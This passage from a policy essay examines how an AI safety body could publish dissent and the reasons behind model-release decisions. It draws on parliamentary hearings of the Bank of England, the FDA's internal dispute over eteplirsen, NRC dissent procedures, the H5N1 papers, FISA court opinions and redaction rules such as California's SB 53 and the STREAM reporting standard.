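Questioning can bring out facts that an institution would not have published, as it did with the Fed's transcripts in 1993.

Questioning by legislators can also test an official's personal conduct. In February 2017 Charlotte Hogg, newly appointed as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee that she had complied with the Bank's code of conduct. She then had to correct her evidence, because she had not declared that her brother held a senior job at Barclays, which the Bank supervises. The committee concluded that she fell short of the standards required for the post. It had no power to remove her, but she resigned. Members of a safety body could have similar ties to AI companies, and public questioning would give them a strong reason to declare those ties early.

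Under questioning, witnesses sometimes concede points that official documents have put more gently. In May 2023 Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank had very big lessons to learn about how it made policy during large shocks. Two months later the Bank announced Bernanke's review. The hearing may have played only a small part in that decision, because the Bank had many other critics.

Hearings fail when legislators don't know enough to recognise a weak answer. An MP who doesn't know that the Bank bases its forecast on the interest rates markets expect won't ask what happens if the markets are wrong. Legislators overseeing a safety body would have a harder task, because they would need to understand the tests as well as the decision, and could hear some of the evidence only in closed briefings. They would probably need their own technical staff, or commissioned papers like the European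 Parliament's.

Partisanship can waste a hearing even when the members are well informed. Depending on their party, legislators may use their five minutes to defend the president or to press the chair to criticise him, and the chair's safest answer is then to say very little.

A less partisan committee can use a longer inquiry to ask questions that a regular hearing doesn't reach. In *Making an Independent Bank of England Work Better* (2023), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee concluded that a lack of intellectual diversity and weaknesses in forecasting had contributed to the Bank's mistakes over inflation. It wanted the Bank to recruit people with a wider range of views and to encourage more internal challenge. It also recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

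The peers relied largely on the opinions of witnesses, and nobody has a good measure of diversity of thought. Still, their conclusion shows a limit of voting records. Frequent dissents on the MPC do not rule out groupthink, because members can disagree about a quarter of a point on interest rates while sharing the belief that inflation will soon return to target. Someone from outside may have to ask about an assumption that no member thinks to question.

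The Treasury Committee took up the subject again in September 2026, when it opened an inquiry into the Bank's independence. It asked whether the MPC had the right range of views, experience and expertise, and whether the changes made after the Bernanke Review were working. In evidence published on 2 December, the Bank argued for keeping the essential principles of the current system but accepted that ministers and Parliament should decide, Financial News reported.

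## Published disagreement in drug and nuclear licensing

Licensing a drug or a nuclear reactor is more like deciding whether to release an AI model than setting an interest rate is. A company applies to sell the drug or build the reactor, and it supplies most of the evidence, including trade secrets. The regulator can attach conditions, but it must eventually approve or reject the application. Disagreement is also more awkward than on an interest-rate committee, where each member has a vote. In a licensing agency, the specialists who examine the evidence usually work for the official who decides, so dissenting may mean contradicting their boss.

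The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes much of this disagreement. A 2007 law requires it to release the main documents behind each approval of a new kind of drug, with trade secrets removed. These must cover disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. The file on eteplirsen, which the FDA approved in September 2016, is unusually frank.

### The evidence for eteplirsen

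Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that affects about one boy in 3,600. Patients' muscles contain almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of movement. Patients gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. The drug makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so they can make a shortened form of the protein. It could suit about 13% of patients, who had no approved drug for the disease.

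The company, Sarepta, based its application mainly on a study of twelve boys. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, then all twelve received the drug. At 24 weeks the treated boys did no better than the placebo group on a six-minute walking test. The FDA's reviewers could not distinguish the boys' decline over about three and a half years from that of untreated patients elsewhere.

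Sarepta could still seek accelerated approval, which the FDA may grant for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients benefit. The company needs good evidence that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the benefit. The change must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which the company must then confirm in another trial. No regulation defines "reasonably likely". An AI safety body will often be in a similar position, because it has to infer how a model will behave in use from its test scores.

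The surrogate here was dystrophin. A 2013 article on the study reported that dystrophin-positive muscle fibres rose to 23% of normal, which greatly excited families. But the study's method counted a fibre as positive however little dystrophin it contained. A better measurement after 180 weeks of treatment showed that the boys had on average 0.93% of the normal amount.

On 25 April 2016 the FDA put the application to a committee of outside advisers, who voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the study did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. They also voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. The six in favour included two patient representatives and a consumer representative; the other ten members voted 7–3 against. More than 50 people had registered to speak, and one FDA official received 2,792 emails urging approval.

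### The dispute inside the FDA

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told the reviewers on 4 May that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even drafts of their written reviews. They persuaded her to wait for muscle samples from a second study, in which Sarepta could compare the same muscle in each boy before and after 48 weeks of treatment. In the twelve boys with usable samples, dystrophin rose by an average of about 0.3% of the normal amount.

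Ellis Unger, who led the office responsible for the application and worked two levels below Woodcock, agreed with the review team that the FDA should refuse approval. He and Woodcock accepted many of the same facts.

| | Unger | Woodcock |
|---|---|---|
| Is dystrophin a suitable surrogate? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the drug increase it? | Yes, in the second study | Yes, with support from both studies |
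| Was the increase large enough? | No, since experts had proposed a minimum of about 10% of normal | Probably, since nobody had established a threshold and small gains could matter |
| Did the boys' physical condition support approval? | No, they declined much as untreated boys do | Yes, some seemed to do better than expected |
| What would a mistake cost? | False hope, infections from intravenous treatment, and weaker standards for later drugs | The loss of a drug that works, for children with a fatal disease |

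Unger compared the drug's effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch of snow from a pavement covered by ten inches. Woodcock argued that delaying the loss of the ability to walk by even six months would be valuable to a family, and that accelerated approval is meant to allow for more doubt.

Woodcock signed her decision on 14 July, and Unger appealed four days later. The FDA's procedures were not designed for a dispute between a centre director and one of her own managers. Normally an employee takes a written objection up the chain of command, and in a serious case the centre director can appoint a panel to review the science. Woodcock and Unger agreed to skip the panel because she had already made up her mind, and the appeal went straight to an agency-wide board that checked whether the centre had followed a fair process.

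Borio (2016), *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, reports the board's findings. The board found that Unger had had an adequate chance to argue his case, and it did not recommend sending the decision back. But it feared that Woodcock's early involvement had discouraged scientific debate. It noted that only Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific arguments, and that she had ruled in her own favour. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do so. Borio, who chaired the board and was the FDA's acting chief scientist, added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

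In his ruling of 16 September, quoted by Lincoln Daily News, Califf deferred to Woodcock's "judgment and authority to make the decision" and found no sign that patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced her. He also warned that the programme's serious shortcomings should not set a broad precedent. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reported that Unger and Borio had both criticised his draft. Califf later said he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). That is a good reason for a commissioner not to overrule scientists, but in this case the scientists disagreed with one another. A safety body should let a dissenter appeal the substance of a dispute to someone who is neither a party to it nor a politician.

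### What readers could learn from the file

Doctors would have learned from an approval notice alone that eteplirsen increased dystrophin and that Sarepta still had to confirm a benefit. They could also learn from the published file that the increase was tiny, that the reviewers had unanimously recommended refusal, and that most of the dispute was over how much dystrophin is enough, which more data of the same kind would not have settled.

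The appeal also revealed a consideration that Woodcock had left out of her decision memorandum. She told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. The legal test concerns the drug's likely benefit, not the company's finances, though she may have been right that refusal would have ended the research.

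Woodcock printed each boy's results, so readers can check her finding that, among the nine who could still walk and had a dystrophin result, those with more dystrophin had lost less physical function. The correlation is about 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The pattern was real, but with so few patients one boy made a large difference, and leaving him out lowers the correlation to about 0.62.

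The file also shows why reviewers kept quiet. Woodcock circulated a draft of her decision on 11 July, and only three people sent comments. Two of them, including Unger, commented only on factual points. One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously, knew the relevant research well but said nothing because Woodcock seemed to have decided. These reviewers thought objecting was useless, which is different from conforming to protect their reputations, as committee members may do. Publishing their comments would not have helped much with that, but a rule that reviewers finish their written recommendations before a superior reveals her view probably would have.

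### Whether later evidence settled the dispute

Later evidence supports the reviewers, though mostly indirectly. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported at the time that the FDA had required Sarepta to run a further trial of eteplirsen. In 2019 the agency approved golodirsen, a sister drug that works on a different section of the gene, based on the same surrogate. Unger had objected again. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, the official who granted Sarepta's appeal, also pointed out that the company had failed to run the eteplirsen trial on time. The FDA approved a third drug of the same type, casimersen, in 2021.

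A placebo-controlled trial of golodirsen and casimersen produced results in November 2025, after nine years. Beaney (2025), in *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint*, reported a difference from placebo of 0.05 steps per second after 96 weeks, which was not statistically significant. Sarepta pointed to numerical trends in the drugs' favour. The result weakens the case for treating a small rise in dystrophin as a sign of benefit, but it does not prove that eteplirsen fails, because the trial did not test it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised these approvals, says that none of the five approved drugs in this family has shown convincing benefits over placebo.

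Outsiders can now check two predictions that Unger made. He expected the approval to become a precedent, and for Sarepta's own drugs it did. He also expected eteplirsen to stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked, because the FDA finds it hard to withdraw a drug that desperate patients believe in. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reported that, after the 2025 trial failed, Sarepta's chief executive said he saw no risk of losing permission to sell the two sister drugs. In March 2026 the FDA agreed to consider them for full approval, though BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* noted that the agency could still withdraw them. A safety body that approves a model on condition of later testing should set a date on which the approval lapses if the developer has not done the tests.

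### Publishing refusals

Until recently the FDA explained its approvals in public but kept most of its refusals secret. It sends a rejected applicant a "complete response letter" listing the application's problems, and companies could decide how much to tell investors. Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases in a 2015 article in the *BMJ*. The companies had included only 14% of the FDA's statements in their press releases. In seven letters the FDA reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

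In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters, mainly for products it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for products it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. A safety body could publish its refusal letters too, with hazardous detail removed, so that a developer could not describe a refusal over dangerous behaviour as a request for more paperwork. But a rejection letter gives only the agency's position, so readers cannot tell from it whether the staff agreed.

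In June 2026 Michael Davis, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, wrote in a memorandum that his predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block an approval for Tzield, a diabetes drug, and had failed to document evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). When Woodcock overruled her staff to approve a drug, she left twelve pages of reasons that others could challenge. In the Tzield case, the public had to rely on an account by a successor who may have had his own reasons to criticise Høeg. A safety body should require written reasons from any official who overrules its staff, whether to allow a release or to stop one.

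### Votes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and has up to five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They vote in writing on most policy questions. The staff send them a paper with a recommendation, and each commissioner returns a sheet marked "approve" or "disapprove", usually with comments. The NRC then publishes the votes and comments along with the commission's instructions to staff, unless the subject is sensitive. The comments resemble the Bank of England's signed paragraphs, but they can run to several pages and often propose changes to the staff's text.

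In February 2012 the commissioners voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted the licence to require the company to complete the safety improvements arising from the 2011 Fukushima accident before it started the reactors. He said he could not support the licence "as if Fukushima had never happened". His colleagues thought the NRC could impose any new requirements through its normal rules. The published reasons showed that he objected to the missing condition, not to the reactor's design.

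### How NRC staff can disagree

Commissioners see only the recommendations that reach them, so the NRC also has procedures for staff who think a recommendation is wrong. The agency expects staff to talk to their supervisors first. If that fails, they have two main formal routes.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| When staff can use it | While a document is still a draft | Once the agency has settled its position |
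| Who may file | An employee who helped to write or review the document | An eligible employee or contractor |
| Who considers it | The managers responsible for the document | A panel of knowledgeable employees, then a senior manager |
| What can follow | A differing professional opinion, once the document is final | An appeal to the NRC's top staff official or, for some offices, the commissioners |

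In July 2023 the NRC (2023) adopted a directive on how to handle differing professional opinions. An employee submits a form explaining the disagreement. The head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, consults the employee about who should sit on a panel. The panel examines the substance of the complaint, which the FDA's board did not do for Unger, and reports its conclusions. That manager then decides and must give the employee reasons. The NRC aims to finish within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle any appeal within another 77.

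Ten months would be far too slow for most release decisions. The 2023 directive introduced a rapid process for some cases, and senior officials can act at once if an opinion concerns an immediate danger. A safety body would need something similar, such as a rule that a written staff objection to a release goes to every voting member before they vote.

Managers review the records to decide what the NRC can release, and its weekly report summarises only opinions that are already public. An employee's objection can therefore be rejected without the public learning of it. Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in a 2013 filing that the reactors should shut down until the operator showed that they could withstand shaking from newly studied faults. The public learned of his opinion in August 2014, when the Associated Press obtained it. The NRC rejected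 his appeal the next month and released the papers.

The directive forbids managers and colleagues to harass, intimidate or retaliate against anyone who takes part. An employee who suffers reprisals can complain to the NRC's inspector general, who investigates independently of her managers. She can still go to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers. The NRC may reward people whose objections prove valuable, and a contractor can ask for extra money to cover the cost of preparing an objection.

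### Do staff use these routes and trust them?

NRC staff file non-concurrences only occasionally, with no more than 25 in any year from 2007 to 2019, according to an NRC chart, at an agency with roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The count alone does not show whether supervisors are resolving most disagreements informally, as the NRC intends, or staff are afraid to file.

The NRC has often checked how well the system works. Its inspector general audited the system in 2000, and the NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002) followed. The panel consisted of a deputy director, four senior managers and one union representative, so a nervous junior engineer was unlikely to feel represented. In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and its "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns. In a further review, the NRC collected complaints and suggestions about the procedures and drafted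 changes to address the most common ones. The 2023 directive was partly a response to this work.

Formal protection for dissent has evidently not been enough, and some NRC staff have preferred to go outside the agency's internal procedures. In 2016 seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical weakness in almost all American reactors petitioned the agency through a procedure meant for the public. Improving the internal procedures was still on the agenda in June 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, gathered former commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the NRC's culture.

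### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

The commissioners have also become less secure. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to cut its expert advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair, without giving a public reason. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators in September that he could be fired any day.

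A deadline can be reasonable, since slow licensing also does harm. But commissioners can now be dismissed at will, so one who writes an honest objection gives the president a signed reason to remove her, and readers may wonder whether one who votes yes felt free to vote no. Published dissent depends on secure tenure, so a safety body that doesn't protect its members from dismissal might do better to publish only a vote count than to copy the NRC's voting records.

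### Does published dissent cause lawsuits or destroy confidence?

Agency lawyers have reason to worry that opponents will quote a dissent in court. Environmental groups challenged the Vogtle licence after Jaczko's vote, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2013. American courts generally let the head of an agency overrule staff or colleagues if the agency explains why and the evidence can support its choice.

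Dissent is more damaging when it exposes a bad process. In 2009 a federal judge found that the FDA gave in to political pressure when it restricted sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. He relied partly on evidence that senior officials had departed from normal procedures and overridden the scientific staff. The lawsuit harmed the FDA, but it was also accountability working as intended. Secrecy would not reliably have prevented it, because courts can order an agency to hand over internal documents.

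The effect on confidence is harder to measure. Sales of eteplirsen reached about $300 million in 2018, so the published dispute did not stop families from wanting it. Anthem, a large health insurer, refused to cover the drug soon after the approval because it did not consider the benefit proven. Some loss of confidence is justified when the evidence is this weak, and insurers and doctors need to know how weak it is before they pay for a drug or prescribe it.

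Publicizing the disagreement gave the FDA's critics an easy reply. When Califf called for the retraction of the misleading 2013 article, the journal's editor dismissed his report as the result of "internal political squabbling", according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*. The editor also offered to examine any evidence of error that Califf sent him. Califf said the two sides within the agency were "still working together", Pink Sheet reported, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The board had heard that at least two members of the review team had left or were leaving because of the decision process and outside pressure. Those pressures came before the FDA published anything.

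Applicants also read the file, which is a subtler drawback of publishing it. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that companies treat the FDA's reasons as a guide to how much evidence they will need. According to CQ Roll Call, Unger feared they would learn from eteplirsen that a director's personal judgement could be enough. Hiding the dissent would not have prevented this, because rivals could see that the FDA had approved the drug on weak data. Later reviewers could at least use the published objections to argue for more evidence.

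## How to give reasons while withholding dangerous details

The FDA could publish its dispute over eteplirsen because dystrophin measurements can't help anyone cause harm. An AI safety body's files will sometimes contain details that would help an attacker. Publishing nothing, as its members may then decide to do, would usually be a mistake, because readers can judge most of a release decision without those details.

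Suppose a committee refuses to approve a model because testers got past its safeguards. It could announce that two teams, working separately, each took no more than a day to get expert-level help with a task in the most serious category of harm. Readers would learn what went wrong, how bad it was and how far to trust the finding, but not the task or the method.

### Sorting a decision by hazard

| Part of the decision | What publication could reveal | Usual treatment |
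|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, conditions and vote | Occasionally, that something people thought impossible can be done | Publish |
| Standard applied | Where the limit lies, so a developer could aim just below it | Publish |
| Strength of the evidence | Who tested the model, for how long, and how sure they are | Publish |
| Test design | Questions that are dangerous in themselves or that a developer could train a model to answer | Case by case |
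| Test results | Which harmful tasks the model does best | Case by case |
| Specific methods and weaknesses | How to misuse the model or defeat its safeguards | Withhold |

Publishing even a conclusion without its reasons can be dangerous, because knowing that a solution exists helps anyone looking for one. But this is rarely a problem for release decisions, because people already know that models can be misused.

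The body can normally describe the number of questions in a test, their format and who marked the answers, while keeping the questions secret. It is usually safe to publish the model's overall score next to that of human experts, but a breakdown by task might show readers what to ask the model for.

If a developer runs a model on its own computers, a weakness may become safe to publish once the developer has fixed it. If people have downloaded the model, the weakness will last as long as their copies do. Other companies' models may share the weakness, so the body would need to check with them before publishing.

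### The available methods

A body can withhold detail in several ways and will often need more than one. A cleared reader is someone with official permission to see the secret material.

| Method | Who usually decides | Who can challenge the decision | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction: removing passages and marking the gaps | The author, or the agency that holds the secret | A court, or an overseer who has seen the full text | Officials hide embarrassing facts, or the gaps give the secret away |
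| Gist: a public summary of the substance | Whoever holds the evidence | Someone who can compare it with the original | It is too vague to be useful, or kinder than the evidence |
| Delay: publishing later | The body, or a law that sets a date | A court, if the date is binding | The danger outlasts the delay, or the date passes and nothing appears |
| Confidential annex: full evidence for named readers | The body, or a law that lists the readers | Legislators or reviewers with access | Somebody leaks it, or its readers cannot tell anyone what is wrong |
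| Independent confirmation by a cleared reader | The body, unless a law appoints the reader | Hardly anyone, since few others have seen the evidence | The reader depends on the body, or confirms less than the public assumes |

The people deciding what to withhold may be the people whom publication would embarrass. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The rule is good, but an outsider looking at a blacked-out page can't tell whether officials obeyed it.

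Some British security cases offer a partial model. When the government relies on evidence that the accused person may not see, the court appoints a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and can argue that the person should see more of it. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must at least learn enough of the case against them to answer it. In an AI release decision, the developer will usually know most of the evidence already but the public will not, so a safety body could appoint a cleared advocate to argue for publication on the public's behalf.

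Honest redactions can still leave clues. Suppose a body publishes models' scores on a test of dangerous abilities but blacks out every alarming one. It also blacks out some harmless scores for other reasons, such as trade secrets. The chance that a blacked-out score is alarming is

q / (q + (1 − q)r)

Suppose a body tests 100 models, 10 of which get alarming scores, and it blacks out all 10 of those scores and 10 of the 90 harmless ones. A reader who sees a blacked-out score should raise the probability that it is alarming from 10% to 50%. If the body withholds every score on that test, she learns nothing from a gap. The body should therefore decide what kinds of information to withhold before it knows the results, although it will then have to hide many harmless scores as well.

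If the body delays publication or keeps evidence in a confidential annex, somebody could also rewrite the evidence before outsiders see it. The body can guard against this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a document and that changes if a single word changes. The body adds a long random string to the annex, calculates the fingerprint of the two together, and publishes it with the decision. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text, but anyone who later receives the annex and the string can check that they match it. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the original annex was accurate.

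### Two bird flu papers

In October 2011 eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, received two unpublished papers by courier, with instructions to protect them and then destroy them. The papers reported that Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects and also ran the board.

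Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the whole board then discussed the papers for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and the main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, but the government announced in December that it would follow the advice.

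No system existed for deciding who counted as approved. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board in March 2012 that American export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Selective release also threatened an international agreement on sharing flu samples. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as an attempt to keep useful information from them. In practice, the board could only choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

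It met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions, after the two scientists had presented further data. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

| | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the Fouchier paper? | Not as revised | Yes, directly |
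| Would it help public health? | Yes, it could improve surveillance of wild viruses and preparation for a pandemic | Perhaps, but not soon, and it might distract from more important mutations |
| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the data could damage it | Important, but the benefits would take time |

The document contains nothing that would help anyone make a virus, but readers could see that the members disagreed about a factual question, how dangerous the altered virus was. The journals later published both papers, so other scientists could judge which side had read the data correctly.

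The published reasons leave some doubt about why the board changed its mind. New data had reassured some members, but Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues told reporters that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to certain data. At least some members may therefore have voted for full publication because there was no other way to share the work. An AI safety body should agree on who may read its confidential annex, and on the rules for sending it abroad, before it has any material to put in it.

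The dissenters also objected to the process. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said he hadn't had enough time to assess some of the new data. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided. Somebody leaked the letter within days. Outsiders asked whether scientists with NIH grants could freely vote to suppress NIH research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that he had considered this, but said he had followed his conscience.

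### Opinions of the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. Its opinions sometimes interpret laws that apply to Americans, and for years those interpretations were secret.

The Justice Department argued that the legal reasoning in surveillance court orders was "inextricably intertwined" with operational details, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*. In 2010 the government set up a voluntary process for releasing important opinions, but FAS's *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* reported that the process had produced no declassified records.

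Senator Jeff Merkley proposed that the government publish a summary of any order it could not declassify. The Senate rejected his amendment in December 2012. Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the surveillance. In August 2013 the government released a redacted opinion from 2011, in which the court had found part of the NSA's collection unconstitutional. Readers could follow the court's reasoning without the redacted passages, so separating the reasoning from the secret details was evidently not very hard.

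A 2015 law then required publication. Under the text on govinfo, the director of national intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, must review each significant opinion and release as much of it as practicable. The director can redact an opinion, or withhold it entirely to protect national security. If the director withholds it entirely, the attorney general must write a public summary of the legal interpretation, with a notice that the summary is not part of the court's opinion. The notice is a sensible precaution, since the attorney general also heads the department that argued the case.

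Congress added a 180-day deadline in 2024, but it runs from the start of the review rather than the date of the opinion. An official who delays starting the review can therefore finish it late without breaking the rule.

An opinion from March 2026 is testing the system. The court renewed a large surveillance programme for a year but objected to how analysts were searching for Americans' messages, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab article that draws on WIRED's reporting. The administration had promised in its documents to review each opinion within 180 days of issue, which meant by 13 September for this one. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported eleven days later that nothing had been published. Two senators demanded an explanation by 6 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke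 on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its misuse of the programme.

Outsiders can't confirm that motive without the opinion. But the government could lawfully have published the attorney general's summary and kept the full text secret. The delay also comes at a bad time, because Congress is deciding whether to restore the programme's statutory basis.

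Going to court is slow. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union and a Yale law clinic asked the surveillance court to unseal its older significant opinions. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Opinions and Orders of this Court* lists the case as closed in November 2020. The challengers lost because the judges decided that the court had no jurisdiction over such requests. On 24 November 2026 the privacy group EPIC instead sued for the March opinion in an ordinary federal court under the Freedom of Information Act. A safety body's founding law should say who can challenge a redaction and where, and should set a deadline that runs from the day of the decision.

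### Asterisks in British intelligence reports

Nine MPs and peers sit on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. They read secret evidence and write a full report, which goes to the prime minister before publication. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister can, after consulting the committee, remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The published report must include a statement of whether anything was removed.

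The committee publishes the same report that the prime minister received, not a rewritten public version, and replaces each cut passage with three asterisks, whatever its length. Readers can see where text is missing but can't tell whether a gap hides a word or a page. The agencies ask for most of the cuts, and the committee makes them explain what harm publishing each passage would do.

A redacted report can still reveal an embarrassing fact if its gaps are marked. In its report on Russia, the committee said it had asked for evidence about possible interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. MI5, the domestic security service, at first sent six lines of text. Asterisks cover part of MI5's answer, but readers can still see how little it sent. Information about procedure is often harmless to national security and very useful for accountability.

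The committee's members are cleared to read the secret material, so they can challenge a redaction from inside, which American campaigners cannot do. But they can't overrule the prime minister, and the Act sets no deadline for him to approve a report for publication. Boris Johnson received the Russia report on 17 October 2019 and did not approve it before the general election that December. The delay was enough to keep it from voters, without any need for redaction. The report came out only in July 2020, once Parliament had a new committee, and an annex with further evidence remains unpublished.

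### California's rule for developers

AI developers now have a redaction rule of their own. California's SB 53, which among other things requires the largest developers to publish safety reports, lets them black out parts of those documents. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a redaction must be necessary to protect

- trade secrets
- the developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
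- US national security

or to comply with a federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose. It must keep the full text for five years.

The duty to explain redactions is the rule's best feature. Readers learn much more from "We removed two test questions that describe a dangerous procedure" than from blacked-out text. A developer would also find it awkward to write such an explanation for a result that was merely embarrassing, because embarrassment isn't one of the permitted grounds.

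But the developer decides what to redact, and the redaction rule does not require it to show anyone the full text. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but would first need some reason to suspect one. The term "trade secret" is also broad, and a company could plausibly apply it to its whole testing method. The law separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a redaction that left readers with a false impression might be illegal.

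Five years is long enough for most investigations, but not all. People may still be using a downloaded model after that, and by then the developer could have lawfully destroyed the evidence it relied on to release the model. An independent authority could keep its own copy of that evidence.

### STREAM: handing the secret to someone else

SB 53 does not require a second reader, but a voluntary standard published a month earlier provides for one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. A report scores one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

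Under the criteria, developers must state which danger a test is meant to detect, how many questions it has, who wrote the marking scheme, which safeguards were active, and how human experts performed. They must also state what the scores mean. In one of the standard's invented examples, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill, while a higher score would call for more testing. Registering the threshold in advance prevents the developer from changing it after seeing the result.

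Two of the criteria would suit a safety body's reasoned reports particularly well, and neither normally involves hazardous detail. Under them, developers state how long their staff had to consider the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

When a criterion calls for dangerous details, the developer can leave them out of the report without losing points, as long as it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party. Several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

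STREAM also asks for a sample question and answer from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out. The standard's example keeps the structure of the question and gives the approximate length of each missing passage, so readers can tell a request for a detailed procedure from a quiz question. The British committee does the opposite and hides the length of its redactions. Both choices make sense, because the length of a missing test answer shows how demanding the test was, whereas the length of a gap in an intelligence report might help someone guess a name.

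The outside party's statement might confirm only that the party received the missing material, or that it read the material and agreed that publication would be dangerous. It might also confirm that the material supports the developer's conclusion, or that the party repeated the test and got a similar result. The public will tend to assume the strongest of these, so the statement should specify what the party did, how long the work took and who paid for it.

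McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could score full marks for accurately reporting a poor test. The report would still be useful, because other specialists could see that the test was poor.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in their Council on Foreign Relations article on the design of an American regulator, propose settling in advance who will see what. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They want three tiers:

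| Tier | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Ratings | Everyone |
| Lab-confidential | Findings | The developer and the regulator |
| Classified | Details of dangerous capabilities | People with security clearance |

Under the proposal, these tiers would be in place from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. A regulator with early access to every leading company's models would also be an attractive target for spies. The proposal includes a small group with security clearances that would use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

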